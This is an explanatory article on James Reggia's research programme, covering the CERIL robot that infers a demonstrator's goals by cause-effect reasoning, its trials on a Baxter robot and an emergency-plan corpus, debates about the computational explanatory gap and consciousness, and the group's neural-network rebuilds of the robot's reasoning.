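# James Reggia's imitation-learning robots and the study of consciousness

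## Why Reggia's group studies consciousness through a robot's reasoning

James Reggia is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who builds neural network models of memory and problem solving. He has used a humanoid robot to study consciousness with Garrett Katz of Syracuse University and Gregory Davis, also at Maryland. A person demonstrates a task once, such as replacing a failed disk drive. The robot's software, CERIL, infers the person's goals, and the robot then pursues them, often with different movements.

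Reggia's group wants to know what it would take for neural networks to do the robot's reasoning, because they suspect that some of the necessary mechanisms accompany conscious thought and are missing from unconscious processing. Reggia, Katz and Davis (2018) make this argument in *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating*, published in Frontiers in Robotics and AI, and call the approach a "credible and achievable route" to a conscious machine. Nobody in the group claims that the robot has experiences.

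### Two explanatory gaps

Two of the several meanings of "consciousness" matter here. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see the yellow of a lemon or to have a toothache. Access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term, is the availability of information for reasoning and controlling behaviour. A technician who notices a red warning light has both. The light looks a certain way to her, and she can use the fact that it is on when making decisions or reporting to a colleague.

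Cleeremans (2005) remarked in *Computational correlates of consciousness* that most computer models of consciousness address access consciousness and not the qualitative side. Reggia's group has changed how it describes which kind it studies. In 2018 the group wrote that by "consciousness" it meant phenomenal consciousness. In *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019) described their work as closest to access consciousness and said they were not trying to create a phenomenally conscious machine.

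The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" in 1983 for the difficulty of explaining how a physical system can have subjective experience. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, illustrates the gap by comparing pain with digestion. Suppose that pain occurs whenever certain nerve fibres fire, and never otherwise. We could know everything about the firing and still not see why it has to hurt. But once a chemist has described how substances in the gut break food down into parts that the body can absorb and use, it makes no sense to accept that description and still doubt that digestion is going on. Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, takes Levine's exact question to be why a given bodily process has this phenomenal character and not some other. People who accept the gap disagree about whether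 it shows that the mind is non-physical, and *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* places Levine among those who think it does not.

Reggia, Monner and Sylvester (2014), in *The Computational Explanatory Gap*, described a different gap, which they defined as our inability to explain how neural computation implements high-level cognitive algorithms, such as those needed for planning, reasoning and decision-making. They introduced the idea to explain why researchers had made real progress in simulating aspects of consciousness on computers but much less in producing a machine that has experiences. A major reason for the slower progress on the second, they thought, was that nobody knew how neural activity produces reasoning. Reggia, Katz and Davis (2020), in *Artificial Conscious Intelligence*, later used the fact that a simulated rainstorm does not make the computer wet to illustrate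 the difference between simulating consciousness and producing it.

Planning a repair shows how the two gaps differ. A technician sees that a drive has failed and decides to open the cabinet, flip the switch, pull the faulty drive and fit a spare. A programmer can write this plan as explicit rules that break the goal of replacing a drive into sub-goals, each with a place for a particular drive and slot, and the program works through them in order. The technician's brain does it with cells that signal to one another, and the computational explanatory gap is our inability to say how. For example, we can't say what in that activity stands for "the faulty drive", or how a pending sub-goal survives while the hands are busy with something else. Even if we could explain all of this, we could still ask Levine's question, which is why there was presumably also something it was like for the technician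 to think the repair through. The computational question arises in the same form for the technician and for a robot.

Reggia's group uses experimental psychology to link the computational gap to consciousness. Unconscious processing is fast, handles several tasks at once and is hard to report on, much like processing in an artificial neural network. Conscious processing is slow, handles one task at a time and can be reported, which makes it more like symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by explicit rules over discrete symbols. The activities that lack a neural explanation are therefore roughly the conscious ones. Reggia and colleagues argue that a neural account must also cover these conscious, reportable activities, but they do not take symbolic reasoning to explain consciousness.

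The comparison dates from 2018. Neural networks can now plan and reason at length, so if the gap is read as a limit on what networks can do, much of it has closed. But the definition concerns understanding, and training a network to plan from examples does not explain how it plans.

Conscious Entities' *a different gap* (2014), a review of the 2014 paper, agrees that the gap exists but questions how Reggia's group describes it. The review doubts that high-level thought consists of algorithms at all, and gives the example of catching a ball. A machine could be programmed to do this by calculating the trajectory, but fielders run forward if the ball's elevation is falling and back if it is rising, and arrive in time without predicting where it will land. If planning and reasoning are like that, the brain contains no tidy algorithm whose neural implementation could be found. This is a concern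 for a project that starts from a symbolic program and tries to rebuild it in neurons. Success would show one way in which networks can reason, but showing that people reason that way would take separate evidence.

### The argument and its target

The 2018 argument comes down to four premises:

1. Some thinking is itself conscious. Experience extends beyond sensations, emotions and mental images.
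2. We do not understand how neural networks carry out thinking of that kind.
3. Building neural networks that do carry it out may reveal mechanisms that occur with conscious processing and not with unconscious processing.
4. Finding such mechanisms would advance the understanding of consciousness.

The robot's job is to supply a definite piece of thinking for the networks to reproduce.

The group calls the kind of mechanism it is looking for a "computational correlate of consciousness". The term comes from Cleeremans, who used it for any principle of information processing that distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing. Cleeremans modelled the idea on the neural correlate, which the philosopher David Chalmers had defined as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness. Under certain conditions, a given state of that system is sufficient for the corresponding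 conscious state. Candidates for neural correlates are features of brains, such as 40-hertz oscillations in the cortex and loops of activity between the cortex and the thalamus. Computational correlates are more abstract. One popular candidate is the sharing of information across a whole network, which can happen in a network of cells or of circuits.

Reggia and colleagues narrow the definition to mechanisms in neural networks. Earlier researchers had proposed hybrid systems in which a symbolic part stands for conscious thought and a neural part for everything else. Symbol processing would then count as a correlate on the broad definition, but such a system still has the computational gap between its two parts. The group also requires that a correlate be absent from unconscious processes. A mechanism found in the circuit that narrows the pupil in bright light is not a correlate of consciousness,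 however prominent it may be in reasoning. This absence is much harder to establish than a mechanism's presence in conscious processes, because it requires a survey of unconscious processes and some agreement about which processes those are.

Even a perfect correlate of consciousness would leave the direction of causation open. It might produce consciousness or be produced by it, or, as Reggia and colleagues noted in 2020, both might have a common cause. The correlate's independence from hardware is also an assumption, which *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* challenges. The paper argues that computation is not sufficient for consciousness and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If so, a computational correlate could be genuine in people but give no evidence about whether a machine that shares it is conscious.

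### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

The premise that some thinking is itself conscious comes from a philosophical position called cognitive phenomenology. Its supporters often give the example of two people who hear the same sentence when only one of them knows the language. The sound is the same for both, but their experiences seem to differ, so supporters conclude that understanding adds something to experience that is not a sensation. They make the same claim about abstract thoughts, which do not seem to come with any fitting mental image.

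Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers are among the philosophers who reject this. They hold that all phenomenal character is ultimately sensory, including whatever accompanies thought. They can reply that the listener who understands also has different mental images and inner speech, and perhaps hears the words divided up differently, so the two experiences differ in sensory ways. The dispute is about whether any difference remains beyond these sensory ones. Introspection is the main way to find out, and the two sides report different results. Both agree that people have conscious access to some of their thinking.

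In 2019, Reggia and colleagues wrote that they find the arguments that thinking has its own phenomenal character compelling and would "simply assume" this conclusion. On this assumption, any model of reasoning might be relevant to the study of consciousness. Most such models manipulate abstract symbols with no sensory content, so they would have little to do with experience if all experience were sensory.

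In a note to the 2019 paper, Reggia and colleagues also say that their main purpose and results stand even if consciousness is purely sensory, because one could still identify which non-conscious cognitive processes contribute to conscious sensory experience. According to a 2020 note, their other points about the computational gap likewise hold whether or not cognitive phenomenology is right.

This leaves the group with a project, though a smaller one. In 2018 the group had written that cognitive phenomenology, "more than anything else", makes the computational gap relevant to consciousness. Without it, the processes that direct a train of thought could be unconscious, even if they supply conscious contents. Their mechanisms would then fail the group's own definition, which requires that a correlate not occur with unconscious processing. A sensory theorist can accept that the contents of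 working memory (the small, short-lived store of information in use during a task) are conscious. Carruthers is one of the philosophers whom the 2019 paper cites for the view that working memory involves conscious processes. But the disagreement matters for the group's candidate correlates, which lie largely in the control of working memory.

### The "easy" problems and the case of vitalism

A second objection is that all of this could be true and still not help explain consciousness. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers divides questions about the mind into "easy" problems and a "hard" one. The easy problems are about how a system performs some function, such as telling stimuli apart, integrating information or reporting its own states, and explaining how the system does it answers them completely. The hard problem is why performing any such function comes with experience.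 Planning and reasoning are functions, so by this division the computational explanatory gap is entirely an easy problem, and closing it would bring us no closer to solving the hard one.

Reggia's group answers that more than fifty years of work have failed to close the gap, even though the brain proves that a solution exists, and that philosophers have done little to explain why. This is a reasonable complaint about neglect, but it fails as a reply to Chalmers because "easy" refers to the kind of answer a problem calls for, and a problem that is easy in that sense can still go unsolved for centuries.

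The group also replies that the two gaps may not be independent. Reggia, Huang and Katz (2017), in *Exploring the Computational Explanatory Gap*, expected that bridging the computational gap would "with high probability" help to demystify the hard problem. By 2019 the group only speculated that it might. In support, they drew an analogy with vitalism, as they had in 2014. Many nineteenth-century scientists believed that living things contain a non-physical force and that physics and chemistry alone would never account for life. Scientists then developed evolutionary theory, worked out the chemistry of metabolism, synthesized organic molecules and discovered DNA's structure. There is still no agreed definition of life, but hardly anyone now finds it mysterious in the way the vitalists did. The group suggests that consciousness may also become less mysterious as we learn how neural networks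 think.

Chalmers had rejected this comparison years before. He points out that vitalists wanted to know how a mere physical system could do things as complicated as reproducing and adapting, not why life accompanied these activities. Their question was about functions, so describing mechanisms could answer it.

LaPorte reached much the same conclusion from the history of vitalism, in criticizing the philosopher John Searle's version of the analogy. One vitalist thesis was that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828 weakened it, and Hermann Kolbe's synthesis of acetic acid from inorganic materials in 1845 weakened it further. Another thesis was that no mechanism could guide the growth of an embryo. Hans Driesch arrived at it in 1891 after separating the two cells of a divided sea urchin egg and finding that each grew into a whole animal.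 Both theses were claims about which mechanisms exist in nature, so experiments could always have overturned them. Some vitalists also held that consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit. LaPorte observes that progress in biochemistry did not settle this question, because it is the mind-body problem itself.

The analogy still shows that competent scientists can be quite wrong in their sense that a phenomenon lies beyond mechanism, and that a mystery can fade before anyone has defined its subject. But it gives no reason to think that consciousness is another such case. That would require an argument that there is nothing to explain about experience except functions. Daniel Dennett holds this position openly, but Reggia's group does not argue for it. The group was more cautious in 2019, allowing that "in a strict sense" its results bear only on cognitive or functionally defined consciousness,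 such as access consciousness. Finding computational correlates would plausibly advance our understanding of that kind of consciousness, but for phenomenal consciousness this is only a hope.

### Why a physical robot

The four premises don't require a robot, and a simulation would be cheaper, but the 2018 paper gives several reasons for building one. Every widely accepted example of consciousness is an embodied animal. A robot acts on a real environment and has to respond to the results, so researchers can study a real relation between its control system and its body. It is also a practical source of realistic input for a model of cognition. Some researchers have proposed that tying internal symbols to a stream of sensory data is itself a correlate of consciousness. The proposal is controversial, but a disembodied program could not be used to test it. The robot is humanoid because the group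 wants to study consciousness as human-like as possible.

These reasons are in slight tension with the appeal to cognitive phenomenology, which was attractive because it made models without any sensory grounding relevant to consciousness. If such models are relevant, a body is optional. The 2018 paper cites Prinz as a proponent of cognitive phenomenology who finds a sensorimotor basis for conscious thought plausible, whereas the 2019 paper correctly places him among the opponents. The robot is best seen as a precaution. If experience turns out to depend on sensing and acting, the group will have a system that does both, though this would not answer the view that consciousness requires a living organism.

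In 2018 the group had also not yet fully put the argument for a body into practice. Neural networks controlled the robot's movements, but its reasoning still ran on symbolic software, and the group's neural models of working memory existed only in simulation. The group meant imitation learning to bring the two lines of work together. To imitate a person's goals, a robot has to reason from actions back to their causes and keep the resulting explanation in working memory while it acts. Both activities are widely regarded as part of conscious thought in people.

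## How the robot infers a demonstrator's goals

CERIL (Cause-Effect Reasoning in Imitation Learning) infers a demonstrator's goals from her actions by abductive inference. It looks for the causes that would best explain the effects, as doctors do when they diagnose a disease from its symptoms. The causes here are intentions, which are goals with slots for particular objects, such as "discard this drive".

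*A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning* (Katz, 2017) gives the fullest account of the system. Its main example is a mock-up of a docking station for hard drives. Each slot has a light that turns red when the drive fails, and a switch that the user has to flip before removing or inserting a drive.

### From a demonstration to a plan

The demonstrator works in SMILE, a simulated tabletop on a computer screen, rather than in front of the robot. She clicks on objects, drags them and selects which hand is acting, and SMILE records this as a transcript. *NeuroCERIL* (Davis, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes the format. Each entry names an action and the objects involved, such as a grasp of the red block by the left gripper, and further records note what changed, such as the block's location. CERIL has to work out what the actions were for, but the transcript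 spares it from having to find a hand in a camera image or decide where one action ends and the next begins.

One of the simplest demonstrations shows how to discard a failed drive. Its transcript has ten events. The right hand grasps the dock's drawer, pulls it out and lets go. The left hand presses the switch for slot 1, grasps drive 1, carries it to the discard bin and lets go. The right hand then grasps the drawer again, pushes it in and lets go. CERIL reduces these events to four intentions: open the drawer, turn off switch 1, discard drive 1 and close the drawer. It also finds an equivalent explanation, in which the third intention is to move drive 1 to a free spot in the discard bin.

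The robot infers goals using cause-effect rules that Katz wrote by hand. Each rule links an intention to an ordered series of smaller intentions or actions that it can cause. For instance, the intention to discard an object can cause the intention to move it to the bin, which can cause a grasp followed by a release. Chaining the rules gives a hierarchy with the recorded actions at the bottom and the most general goals at the top. The same actions often have several possible causes. If the demonstrator puts a drive down on top of the dock with her left hand, she may have wanted it there or needed a free hand to press a switch.

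The inferred goals still refer to the drive and switch in the demonstration. When the robot, a two-armed Baxter made by Rethink Robotics, faces the physical dock, a matching procedure pairs each object in the demonstration with a real one. It compares colours, shapes and the way parts fit together, and mostly ignores position. Suppose the goal is to discard drive 1, which was beside a red light in the demonstration. If the real dock has drives in slots 2 and 3, and only the third light is red, the procedure pairs slot 1 with slot 3 and the robot discards the drive in slot 3.

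A hierarchical planner then uses the rules in reverse, from goals to movements. It breaks each goal into smaller ones until it has joint angles for the robot's arms. If one way of achieving a goal fails, perhaps because an arm can't reach, the planner backs up and tries another.

The resulting plan can differ considerably from the demonstration. In the most complicated dock task, the demonstrator swapped two drives by taking one out with each hand and putting each into the other's slot. Baxter's left arm has trouble reaching the slots, so the planner produced a different sequence, with hand-offs that the demonstration did not contain. The right gripper pulls out the first drive and passes it to the left, which sets it down on top of the dock. The right gripper then moves the second drive into the empty slot, takes the first drive back from the left gripper and inserts it where the second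 had been.

### Covering the actions with few causes

CERIL's inference extends parsimonious covering theory, which Reggia developed with Yun Peng for problems such as medical diagnosis. In the original theory, a set of disorders covers a patient's symptoms if every symptom has at least one possible cause in the set. One then chooses among the covers by parsimony, or simplicity. Katz extended the theory to handle the order of events and chains of causes, because actions come in sequence and goals have sub-goals. A series of intentions covers a demonstration if the rules can expand it into exactly the recorded actions, in the recorded order.

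Take a knowledge base with three rules:

- X can cause A, then B.
- Y can cause C.
- Z can cause A, then B, then C.

A demonstrator does A, B and C. X can explain A and B, Y can explain C, and Z can explain all three. The list A, B, C trivially covers itself, and X followed by C is also a cover. CERIL discards both because a rule could still replace part of each with a higher cause, such as C with Y. This leaves X followed by Y, and Z alone, which Katz calls top-level covers. Neither contains an unnecessary goal, since X and Y explain different actions. The criterion of minimum cardinality keeps the covers with the fewest goals, so it selects Z.

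The shorter explanation requires less coincidence, which is one reason to prefer it. Suppose each intention has a one in a hundred chance of arising, independently of the others, and always produces its actions. Z then has a prior probability of 1 in 100, while X and Y have a joint probability of 1 in 10,000. Earlier work on covering theory showed that the shortest covers tend to include the most probable one if causes are rare, about equally common and likely to produce their effects. That result is for a single layer of causes without ordering, and Katz leaves open how far it applies to intentions. If people often did X and Y together and hardly ever did Z, the shortest explanation would usually be wrong, and CERIL has no probabilities with which to correct the error.

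Inferring general goals also has a practical benefit. If Z could also cause D and E, a robot that has inferred Z can use them when A is impossible, while a robot that has inferred only X and Y has no alternative to A.

### What Katz proved about the algorithm

Katz proved that the inference algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it returns all the top-level covers of the demonstration and nothing else. Both guarantees are relative to the knowledge base, so the algorithm can't find the demonstrator's real goal if no rule includes it. If there are several covers, the proof doesn't establish which one she had in mind.

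The first of the algorithm's two stages finds every intention that could, on its own, account for each unbroken stretch of the demonstration. For a fixed knowledge base, the time this takes grows no faster than a polynomial in N, the number of recorded actions. The polynomial's highest power of N is M² + 1, where M is the number of steps in the longest series that one rule can produce. M was at most 6 in the domains that Katz tested, which gives a highest power of at most 37. This is a loose worst-case bound, and most rules produce only two or three steps.

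The second stage joins the intentions in sequence to form covers of the whole demonstration. Its running time is polynomial in N and in the number of top-level covers, but that number can grow exponentially with N.

### Trials on the robot

Katz taught Baxter four dock skills: discarding a failed drive, replacing it with a spare, replacing it with a working drive from another slot, and swapping a failed drive with a working one. Baxter received two demonstrations of each skill and imitated each one from four new, randomly generated starting states, for a total of 32 trials. Three more demonstrations showed how to arrange toy blocks into the letters "IL", "AI" and "UM", which added 12 trials. In each trial, the robot worked from one demonstration and the hand-written knowledge, without learning from earlier trials.

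On inspection, the plans were correct in all 44 trials, but Baxter sometimes failed to carry them out. Three dock trials failed because one drive jammed in its slot, the robot dropped another during a hand-off, and an arm knocked over a third. With the blocks, 97% of moves succeeded, but errors accumulated over a whole structure, so the robot completed only 75% of the trials. The perfect planning score is good evidence that the method works on a real robot, though the tasks were deliberately simple and the person who tested the system also wrote its rules.

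In the block demonstrations, the number of possible explanations grows quickly with the number of moves. The "UM" demonstration has 39 recorded actions, three for each of 13 block moves, and CERIL found 8,192 top-level covers for it in just under a second. The rules allow two readings of each move. The demonstrator may have had the single goal of getting the block to its place, or two successive goals, getting it into the gripper and then getting it to its place. Two readings for each of 13 moves give 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations, only one of which has the minimum number of goals.

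*Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* adds that Baxter learned maintenance tasks on an arrangement of pipes and valves. Katz also describes this scenario but reports trial numbers only for the dock and the blocks.

### Five thousand emergency plans

A larger test of the inference used the Monroe Plan Corpus instead of a robot. The corpus contains 5,000 computer-generated plans for dealing with emergencies in a county in New York State, each serving one goal, such as clearing a car wreck or repairing a power line. CERIL received each plan's low-level actions and a partial reconstruction of the state of the world at each step, and had to infer the goal. Other researchers had written the corpus's planning rules, but Katz had to recode them to run from effects to causes.

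Katz stopped the program on 162 plans after ten minutes. For the other 4,838, CERIL's explanations included the true goal 4,796 times, or 99.1%. Counting the stopped runs as failures lowers this to 95.9%. Some of the misses may come from errors in the corpus, which includes plans where a crew climbs into a vehicle and out again without going anywhere.

CERIL often returned more than a thousand explanations for a plan. For example, a call to the federal emergency agency could be about a hazard on any road in the county. Keeping only the shortest explanations left the true goal as the only candidate in 3,898 plans, about 80% of those that finished. Earlier systems had scored between 97.4% and 99.8% on this corpus, by different measures but with at most four guesses per plan, so CERIL's 99.1% doesn't show that it recognizes goals better.

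The corpus also makes the rule of choosing the shortest explanation look better than it is. Every plan came from a single goal, so the true explanation always has length one and the rule can never discard it. Katz therefore removed the topmost goals from the knowledge base, so that CERIL had to explain each plan by lower-level goals, often several in sequence. Katz then compared seven criteria of parsimony on both versions. Three of these criteria matter most. Accuracy is the share of plans for which a criterion kept the true explanation.

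| Criterion | Explanations it keeps | Accuracy, original corpus | Accuracy, modified corpus | Left for the "UM" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cardinality | Those with the fewest goals | 100% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Irredundancy | Those with no goal to spare | 100% | 100% | 8,192 |
| Minimum parameters | Those with the fewest different objects and places | 93.1% | 95.2% | 1 |

The accuracy figures exclude plans on which the programs ran out of time, and only 2,861 plans in the modified corpus had an unambiguous right answer. Earlier work on covering favoured irredundancy on theoretical grounds, but it retains the correct answer largely because it retains almost every candidate.

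Katz himself proposed the minimum parameters criterion. Suppose a work crew goes to the town of Mendon and someone clears a wreck. The criterion favours a wreck on the road out of Mendon over one on a road elsewhere, because the first explanation involves fewer places. On the modified corpus, minimum parameters left at most 16 explanations for 90% of the plans, while minimum cardinality left more than a hundred for 42% of them. However, minimum parameters eliminated the true explanation about one time in twenty. Minimum cardinality, which favours the fewest goals, is thus a good test of simplicity when one goal explains all the actions, but it can be a poor filter when someone pursues several goals in a row.

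### Comparing people with the robot

The group also tested whether people can learn these tasks from one demonstration. The University of Maryland's *Supplemental Information* to the group's 2018 journal article on the algorithm describes the test, which involved five people unfamiliar with the project. They watched SMILE videos of two dock tasks and two block tasks, then did the tasks with real objects in slightly different starting positions. After one viewing, they succeeded in 9 of 10 dock trials and 8 of 10 block trials. The sample is small, but the results suggest that learning from one demonstration was a reasonable target for the robot.

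Later comparisons used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If the correct sequence is to open the drawer, flip the switch, remove drive 2 and close the drawer, a participant who forgets the switch is at distance 1. If she also removes drive 3 instead of drive 2, she is at distance 2. The University of Maryland's project page, *Imitation Learning by Cognitive Robots*, reports that people's distance from a reference sequence fell as they practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs.

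Gentili, Katz and Reggia (2022) describe a similar improvement on the dock task in *A Neurocognitive Approach to Robotic Cause-Effect Reasoning During Learning*, their final report to the US Office of Naval Research. Mental workload also fell with practice, but more slowly when the actions were hard to group into chunks. The researchers also derived possible counterparts of mental workload from CERIL, and these changed in a way "reminiscent" of the human pattern.

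The report gives no figures for that resemblance, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is. The Levenshtein distance compares only actions. A person and a program could produce identical sequences by completely different reasoning, so a small distance wouldn't show that CERIL thinks through a repair as a technician does.

### Explaining an action in words

CERIL can also answer questions about its plans, such as why the robot picked up drive 2 with its right hand. The software represents the plan as a graph that links goals to their sub-goals, actions to the conditions they require, and desired facts to the actions that achieve them. An answer is a path through this graph from a fact about the final state to the action in question. In this case, the final fact might be that light 2 is green. That fact alone would not explain the action, but the path also includes the steps between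 them. Removing drive 2 empties the slot, which makes room for the spare, which turns the light green.

A thousand or more such paths can connect a single action to a single final fact. CERIL again chooses the shortest, which left between one and three per pair in the two plans for which Katz counted paths. It then puts the path into English using phrases written by the programmer. *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* shows one such answer, about why the robot closed a ball valve, and calls the wording "a bit stilted". The group is interested in these answers not only for usability but also because psychologists treat verbal report as evidence of conscious awareness.

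The answers come from the structure of the plan, so they give real reasons for including an action. Katz judged them reasonably convincing but left user tests to future work.

### What CERIL learns and what its programmers supply

Before the first demonstration, a programmer has to describe every object's shape and the ways to grip it, the actions the robot can perform and their effects, and the rules that connect intentions. The programmer has to write the rules twice, once for planning and once for inference, because CERIL stores them as ordinary program code, which software can't in general run backwards.

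CERIL then learns how to combine known intentions into a new task. Katz compares this to parsing a new sentence using known words and grammar rules. CERIL can also store what it learns as a new intention. After a demonstration of switching off a slot and throwing away its drive, Katz labelled the skill "discard bad drive". CERIL then used this intention twice to explain a longer demonstration in which two drives went into the bin. It can add new intentions only by combining ones it already has.

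CERIL learns from a single demonstration only in this limited sense. The five human participants also came to the dock with a great deal of prior knowledge, but they had acquired it from experience, which CERIL cannot do.

Robot imitation learning has largely moved toward networks that learn from camera images, so nobody has to write rules about drives and switches. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a teacher guides a robot arm through several examples of a task and a network learns to map images and arm positions to movements. But the recordings show what the teacher does but not why, which is the problem CERIL was built to solve. If a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl during training, the robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, and it will fail when the bowl is gone.

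Dai and colleagues have the teacher put markers on the objects that matter and say aloud what she is doing. Training uses these cues to filter the images, and afterwards the robot works without the cues. In simulation and on a real arm, this method performed better than methods that leave the robot to find the relevant features alone, especially in situations it hadn't seen in training.

CERIL avoids the mistake with the bowl because its input already names the objects that the demonstrator handled. Its knowledge of why people act comes from a programmer in advance, while CIVIL's comes from the teacher during the lesson. CIVIL can process raw images, which CERIL's inference never receives. CERIL produces a list of goals that a person can read and a planner can achieve by means other than those demonstrated.

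Davis and colleagues point out, though, that CERIL has two defects as a model of human reasoning. It lists every plausible explanation of a demonstration, such as 8,192 for stacking 13 blocks, which is more than a person could hold in working memory. It also makes several passes through a finished demonstration, whereas people start forming explanations while they are still watching. A neural copy of CERIL would have both defects, so the group gave the neural version a different procedure.

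## Rebuilding the robot's reasoning in neural networks

The group replaced CERIL's conventional software with neural networks in stages, starting with the control of the robot's arms and ending with NeuroCERIL, which infers goals. NeuroCERIL reaches the same explanations as CERIL, but its designers wrote the procedure it follows. This limits how far it can close the computational explanatory gap, our inability to explain how neural networks carry out high-level cognition.

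### Arm movements

When CERIL's planner sends a gripper to a drive, the target position has to be converted into movements of the arm's joints. The group used DIRECT, a neural model from 1993, for this conversion. DIRECT learns by "babbling", which means making random joint movements and learning how each one moves the gripper. To reach a target, it repeatedly compares the gripper's position with the target and makes joint movements that reduce the difference.

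*Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* describes Baxter's behaviour with DIRECT as "virtually unchanged" on the dock and the pipes, but gives no trial numbers. The replacement did little to narrow the computational gap, since neural networks were already good at controlling movement.

DIRECT needed higher-level control because it takes roughly the shortest path to a target, which may require a turn the robot's wrist is unable to make. Unscrewing a part also requires a counterclockwise turn, even if a clockwise turn would reach the same angle sooner. The group planned to let a higher-level module override DIRECT in such cases, using a mechanism from an earlier network that played a card game.

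### A network that controls its own memory

Jared Sylvester and Reggia built this network, GALIS, to play a matching game. The cards lie face down, and the player turns over two at a time, removing them if they match and turning them back over if they don't. To finish quickly, the player has to remember which cards were where.

GALIS stores visual inputs as attractors, which are patterns of activity that a recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) tends to settle into. The network creates attractors by Hebbian learning, which changes each connection according to the joint activity of the two units it links. Suppose four units have the activities +1, +1, −1 and −1. One application of the rule makes connections positive between units with the same activity and negative between units with opposite activities. If the network later starts from +1, +1, −1 and +1, the first three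 units all push the fourth back to −1, and the network recovers the stored pattern.

In GALIS, each pattern combines a card's identity with its location, so either half can retrieve the other. One look at a card is enough to store it. These memories decay, and new ones displace them.

A separate network stores the instructions for playing, also as attractors. Further connections link each instruction to its successor and make the current attractor unstable after a while, so activity moves to the next. The group calls this learned series an itinerant attractor sequence. GALIS can store several of them, such as sequences for when no cards, one card or two cards are face up.

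Each instruction acts on the rest of the system through nine gates. If a unit in the module that points at cards has activity *a* and the module's gate has value *g*, the unit's output is *g* × *a*, so the activity passes unchanged when the gate is 1 and is blocked when it is 0. Other gates determine whether working memory stores the card in view. The group calls this top-down gating, because one module switches the activity, connections or learning of others on and off.

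GALIS solved all of the several hundred randomly generated card problems it was given. Reggia and colleagues report that, with suitable parameter values, the number of rounds it needed rose with the number of cards in a way qualitatively similar to the human pattern. In *Engineering neural systems for high-level problem solving* (2016), Sylvester and Reggia also compared GALIS with a symbolic program and reported that its performance "qualitatively (and sometimes quantitatively)" matched that of both the people and the program.

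In separate simulations, the group found a human-like memory capacity on the n-back task, in which a person watches a series of items and reports whether each matches the item *n* places earlier.

These results make GALIS a reasonable model of how people perform on such tasks, but they are weak evidence that people use attractors and gates. If a symbolic program performs much as people do, the number of rounds may depend mainly on the strategy and on how much the player remembers. A system with quite different mechanisms could then produce the same curve.

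### A programmable neural computer

GALIS could store separate facts but couldn't build them into a hierarchy of goals, and it had no adequate way to erase a memory on demand. Reggia's group therefore decided to develop a general-purpose neural computer and run CERIL's reasoning on it. Katz, Davis and colleagues (2019) describe the result in *A programmable neural virtual machine based on a fast store-erase learning rule*.

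The neural virtual machine works like an ordinary computer. Each register is a group of artificial neurons that holds one symbol at a time as a pattern of activity across the group. A programmer writes simple instructions, such as copying a symbol to another register or jumping to a different line if two symbols match. The machine stores these instructions in its connections and executes them by opening and closing gates.

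To write a symbol to memory, the machine associates the pattern for an address, x, with the pattern for the symbol, y. W is the matrix of connection weights from the address neurons to the register neurons. The store-erase rule changes these weights by

ΔW = (σ⁻¹(y) − Wx) xᵀ / (ρ²N)

Here N is the number of address neurons, ρ is the size of each neuron's activity once it has settled, and σ converts a neuron's input into its activity. So σ⁻¹(y) is the input that would produce the new symbol, and Wx is the input the address currently produces. The rule stores the new association and subtracts the old one in a single step.

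This small example leaves out σ and uses only activities of +1 or −1, so ρ is 1. Address 1 has the pattern (+1, +1), symbol b is (+1, −1) and symbol c is (−1, −1). All weights start at zero. The table shows what happens when the machine stores b at address 1 and then replaces it with c. The last row shows what would happen if a plain Hebbian rule, which has no erase term, added c instead.

| Step | Weights into neuron 1 | Weights into neuron 2 | Input from address 1 |
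|---|---|---|---|
| Store b | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | (+1, −1), which is b |
| Replace b with c | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | (−1, −1), which is c |
| Add c to b without erasing | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | (0, −2), a blend of b and c |

A second address with the pattern (+1, −1) would keep its contents throughout. Its pattern is orthogonal to that of address 1, meaning that multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives zero.

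Katz and colleagues proved that if all address patterns are orthogonal, the rule retrieves the latest symbol exactly, however many times the machine has overwritten earlier ones. For random patterns, they proved only that retrieval tends in the right direction on average. Random patterns also required networks roughly twenty times as large. They knew of no earlier rule of exactly this form, but it is close to the delta rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960, which also changes weights in proportion to the remaining error.

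Given enough neurons, the machine memorized and recalled lists of up to 40 letters. It also executed randomly generated programs of up to 512 lines, and at every step its registers held the same symbols as those of a conventional simulator. But Katz and colleagues call it a major limitation that the machine can learn only complete, "pre-authored programs". They also calculated in advance the connections that interpret the instructions, so the machine did not learn these from experience either.

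### Storing hierarchies and running Lisp

Inferring goals requires a memory for goals within goals. *Compositional Memory in Attractor Neural Networks with One-Step Learning* (Davis, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which a single attractor can lead to several others. A context pattern briefly silences some of the neurons, and which neurons it silences determines which attractor comes next. For example, one context could lead from the pattern for "replace the drive" to the first sub-goal, and another could lead to the drive to be replaced. The connections store the whole structure, so the network doesn't have to keep every part of it active.

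A year later, in *NeuroLISP*, Davis, Katz and colleagues presented a network that runs programs written in part of Common Lisp, a programming language long used in AI. Davis (2022) reports in *A Neurocomputational Model of Causal Reasoning and Compositional Working Memory* that NeuroLISP learned unification, a way of matching symbolic expressions that contain blanks. For example, unifying "grasp *object* with *gripper*" with "grasp the red block with the left gripper" fills in both blanks. Goal inference uses unification to check that an action fits a rule.

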